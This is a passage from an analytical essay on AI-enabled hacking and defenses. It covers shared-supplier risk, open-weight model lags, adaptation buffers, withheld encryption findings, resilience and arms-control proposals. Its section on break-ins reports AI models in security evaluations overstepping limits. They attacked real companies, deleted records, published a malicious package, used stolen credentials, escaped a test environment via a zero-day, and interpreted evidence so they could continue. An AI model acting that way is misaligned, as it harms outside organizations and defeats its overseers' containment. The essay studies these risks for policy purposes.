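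Sharing a supplier can still be worthwhile, because a large supplier may be better defended than a hospital on its own. If the supplier's chance of failure is only 0.1%, the average falls to one closure a year. The hospitals are then better off overall unless each closure does more than ten times as much harm when they all close at once. A supplier can also send out a repair through a shared system as quickly as a mistake.

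Google's outage is good evidence that one fault can cross every region of a system, but it involved neither an attacker nor an AI model. AI could create a similar dependence if many defenders used the same few models to look for flaws. In the bug-finding tests, separate runs of one model agreed with each other much more than with human experts. A flaw a widely used model tends to miss could therefore stay unfixed in thousands of organizations at once. No recorded attack has exploited such a blind spot on a large scale.

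### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Weapons can hurt bystanders before anyone uses them in a fight. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its scientists expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the reaction. As Bostrom recounts, fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

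A much smaller accident of this kind happened during AI testing in 2026. To learn how dangerous a new model could be, AI developers have it attack invented companies inside a closed network and search for hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that some of the company's models had broken into real organizations during these exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the machines connected.

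Meta disclosed a similar break-in the following week, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three more in September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). By then, Anthropic had found a fourth incident of its own.

| Model | What it did during the test |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one, downloaded user data and deleted records |
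| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
| an internal Anthropic model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into third parties' systems after failing to end its task |
| a Meta model | exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google's Gemini | entered three companies' systems with guessed passwords or credentials that it found in public |

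The three developers had used the same outside testing company, Irregular, which traced Meta's and Google's incidents to the same problem as Anthropic's. This was a small shared failure, in which one kind of mistake affected three rivals that had each expected the tests to be sealed.

Irregular's setup didn't cause every case. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in the best-known one. In that case, OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day to get out of OpenAI's own test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

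A correct setup would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the models' behavior contributed too. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had generally treated the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

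These incidents also show that an average rate can be misleading. In July, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were repeats of one exercise against the same company, so they weren't independent. When UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, ran a different exercise 122 times with several models, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in ten runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in those runs.

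The two rates measure somewhat different things, but the gap between them suggests that most of the danger came from a few faulty tests and a few models. Repeating a faulty test would probably cause another break-in, but running a properly sealed one ten times as often might add almost no risk. The rate can also change with the model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

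None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe. The models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards in its public products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are strong evidence that AI can harm outsiders when nobody intends it to, but it is an assumption that such accidents could grow from stolen passwords into a disaster.

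Deterrence can't prevent this kind of harm, because nobody decides to cause it. Victims may not notice it. One of the systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to a security company that routinely scans new software for malicious code. The model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database. When Anthropic contacted the affected organizations in July, neither of the two it reached had detected the break-in.

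## Which responses lower the stakes, and which only keep pace?

Deterrence can't prevent accidents or stop a gang that nobody can identify, so governments and AI companies have to limit the harm in other ways. The expected yearly cost of hacking, *A* + *D* + *N* × *p* × *L*, shows where they can act.

| Response | What it changes | How attackers could answer |
|---|---|---|
| a better email filter | *p*, the odds of each attack | reword the email |
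| a patch that everyone installs | *p* | look for another flaw |
| withholding a powerful model | *N*, the number of attempts | wait for a similar model that anyone can download |
| backups and paper procedures | *L*, the loss from each success | steal records and threaten to publish them |
| an agreement between rivals to slow down | the speed of the race, and so *A* and *D* | cheat |

If attackers make 100 attempts a year (*N*), each with a one-in-ten chance (*p*) of causing a $1 million loss (*L*), then halving any of the three saves $5 million a year on average. But some savings last longer than others. A new filter only keeps pace if a gang can beat it that afternoon by rewording its emails. If every hospital patches its infusion pumps, the gang permanently loses one way in.

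### Putting defense first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he applies the idea to defenses against physical attacks, disease, hacking and false information. He adds that these defenses shouldn't depend on giving central authorities more power, because those authorities can be dangerous themselves.

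In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a related principle, *differential technology development*, which concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and funders can delay a technology that raises risk, or bring forward one that lowers it. The risk-lowering technology could make the risky one safer, defend against it, or replace it with something less dangerous. Suppose terrorists will be able to use a new tool from 2030 and the defense against it will be ready in 2035. Delaying the tool by two years and speeding up the defense by three would close the gap.

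Buterin relied mainly on speeding up defenses. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, they argued, there isn't time to build all these defenses, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. One of his answers was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to secure unprotected servers even if an attack would mainly harm other people.

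The 2026 essay that invented Countryland and Stateground makes a different criticism, aimed at "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mostly depends on building defensive technology faster. Such technology can move the danger elsewhere, as when Countryland's walls made it safer for Stateground to release its germs. It can also unsettle a rival, as in the essay's example of missile defense.

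Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If the rival fires everything, 900 missiles get through, so the shield hardly helps. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. The rival can no longer rely on being able to retaliate, even if the owner built the shield only to protect its people. The rival may then build more missiles, or attack before the shield is ready. The United States and the Soviet Union took this problem seriously enough to sign a 1972 treaty limiting their missile defenses.

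The essay concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. This argument is strong for states but weak for criminals and terrorists. A hospital that patches the software on its pumps doesn't alarm other hospitals, and diplomacy can't reassure a ransomware gang. The essay partly concedes this when it says that a person acting alone with a germ is always the attacker.

Between states, the best response is to choose defenses that don't reward striking first. A missile shield does reward it, because it works best against a country that has already lost most of its missiles. A software patch works equally well against a surprise attack and against retaliation, so if both countries install it, neither gains by attacking first. Publishing a defense for everyone to use, as Buterin favors, makes it more likely that both countries will have it. This approach doesn't cover every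 case, but it gives funders a way to choose among defenses.

### How long is the head start?

When a technology helps attack and defense about equally, the order in which people get it matters. In *staged access*, a developer gives a new model to defenders before releasing it widely, as Project Glasswing did with Mythos. Defenders lose this advantage when attackers can get an equally capable model, often an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

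In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open-weight model on their index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a slightly shorter gap. The study tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older than itself, and on the networks it matched closed models seven months older.

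In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared general ability by finding when a public closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score.

| Estimate | Skill measured | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
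| Raschka, December 2026 | general | 93 days, or about 3 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days overstates the head start that defenders had in this case. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, on November 4, 64 days after an equally good closed model became public. The lag grew to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Attackers could already download Kimi for the last 29 of those days.

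Other figures suggest that defenders have longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to real ability. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and sharing those models with defenders sooner would lengthen the head start.

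When the head start ends, attackers may also get the skill for less money. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight, but that model didn't get as far.

### Can defenders use the time?

The median company takes 43 days to install a critical patch, so six and a half months leaves about 150 days to find the flaw and write the patch. That is plenty for a single flaw, but by early November, about seven months after Mythos appeared, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

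Writing a patch can even help attackers for a while, because open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers would have to publish fixes later or deliver them sooner to prevent this, since a longer head start would not.

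Defenders are at least trying to use the time. After "Black October", a burst of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that reports of overstretched security teams seemed like "the system working", with more people helping to patch the internet. But he also expected the surge of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

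Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time before a dangerous skill spreads. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the best AI at any moment, which keeps getting more expensive to build, from a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper. A government can track the few companies able to build the best model. But a terrorist who wants to shut down a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job, and such a model may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. The delay may be even shorter for general performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at a year or less.

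Toner compares this with an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would use the buffer to prepare, and much of the preparation doesn't need to involve AI. Governments could teach power and water companies about coming attacks, plan how to recover from a large one, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous skills earlier. If officials forecast a skill six months before the first model has it, and it takes another six months to spread, they have a year to prepare.

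Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. In the second case, there might be no buffer. If armies took about 20 years to adapt to a new weapon, a country's water companies would find it hard to adapt in a year or two.

### Keeping dangerous skills from spreading

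Moonshot tried to limit what attackers would get from Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement, and attackers still got a far better tool than before.

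These were Moonshot's own figures, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out. A later test gives little reason to think the cut made the model safe. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so its level of skill reached the public in about five months. The test can't show how well Kimi would have done without the cut.

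A restriction like this also lasts only until another developer releases an equally good model without it. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. The measured lags suggest this was slightly overstated, since a few months can be enough to fix an important flaw. Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban wouldn't have applied to Moonshot or Z.ai.

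In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to a discovery rather than a model. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that they had told the US government and would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer *post-quantum* encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

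Secrecy is more useful here than it was for Kimi, because a replacement already exists and the secret has to hold only until people have installed it. If someone hostile has a 30% chance each year of finding the same weakness, they have an 83% chance of finding it before a five-year move is finished, but only a 16% chance if the move takes six months. However quickly everyone moves, a spy agency that has already recorded encrypted messages can still read them once it learns the method.

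The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing this kind of research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people learn whether to trust encryption by trying to break it, and that holding back legitimate researchers wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which supports her argument whether or not they found the same ones. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she also thinks the findings call for more adaptable defenses but don't show that today's encryption is failing.

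Her argument counts against stopping the research, and the companies cite it to explain why they continue. It counts less against withholding an attack while people install the replacement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) raises a separate objection, that two companies and the officials they consult now hold knowledge that everyone else's security depends on. The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so a hospital can't work out which of its systems to replace first. Outside experts can't judge how urgent the problem is either, and the government's notices differed. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat".

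### Making a successful attack matter less

Defenders who can't count on keeping every attacker out can try to limit the damage when one gets in. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats *resilience* as a society's capacity to adapt, and calls for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to change what AI can do. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology itself.

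Resilience can lower costs without changing who wins. In the earlier contest between a gang and a hospital, a break-in would earn the gang $1 million and cost the hospital $4 million. If good backups and practice working on paper cut the hospital's loss to $400,000 and the gang's earnings to $100,000, each side has a tenth as much at stake, even if the gang still gets in.

| | Before | With backups and practice |
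|---|---|---|
| Gang's spending | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| Hospital's spending on security | $640,000 | $64,000 |
| Chance that the gang gets in | 20% | 20% |
| Hospital's expected cost | $1.44 million | $144,000 |

The hospital saves about $1.3 million, minus the cost of the backups and practice. Relative power is unchanged, but the stakes have fallen by nine-tenths because the prize has shrunk, which is the opposite of what the warning about AI predicts.

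Making a hospital resilient also doesn't require predicting how the next attack will work. Staff who can run a ward on paper can do so after a ransomware attack, a failed update or a flood. Similarly, stored respirators could help against a new germ.

The saving depends on the attacker wanting money. A lower ransom won't make a group that wants to kill patients spend less, and the hospital in the model has just cut its security budget by 90%. Backups also give incomplete protection unless the hospital tells others how the intruders got in. Recovery planning can't help if nobody survives, so resilience helps most with large disasters that stop short of extinction.

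### Agreeing to stop racing

Rivals could also save money by agreeing to compete less. But in the earlier contest for a $1 million prize, either rival could gain about $68,000 by secretly breaking such an agreement, so it would fail unless cheating carried a penalty.

Even imperfect inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If a cheater who gets caught pays a $200,000 penalty, inspectors need to catch only about one cheater in three to wipe out the $68,000 gain. But if cheating could win a lasting military lead, the gain would be far larger, and even a small chance of getting away with it might be tempting. Buterin argues more generally that whoever finds the most deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead.

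The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recounts that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Nuclear agreements were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can monitor. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that people can copy in secret and run on their own machines. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that such models have ended any hope of detecting misuse with methods borrowed from nuclear inspections.

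Building a leading model leaves physical traces, because it takes huge data centers full of specialized chips. Toner thinks controls on those chips could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, even though they couldn't stop terrorists from using older models. Buterin describes an emergency brake in which each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The approvals would be the same for every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's.

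Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, which would slow attackers and defenders alike. The pause could still favor defenders, because a hospital's 30-day wait for approvals matters less when hackers' tools aren't improving every month. But chipmakers would have to build the control into their chips before anyone needed it, and armies might refuse chips that outsiders could switch off. Buterin notes that governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

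Another proposal relies on threats rather than trust. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centers. This needs no treaty, but states would still have to find out what their rivals' projects were doing, and a wrong guess could start a war.

Governments may find it easier to cooperate against a shared enemy. Delegations from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and security since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of both delegations, explores whether the US and China could work together against misuse of AI by non-state groups. Neither government gains if a terrorist group releases a pathogen, so each has less reason to cheat than in an agreement about its own weapons. They could share warnings or screen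 DNA orders without revealing what their armies can do. They still couldn't take back a model that such a group had already downloaded, and Buterin's brake deliberately exempts consumer computers, on which the group might run it.
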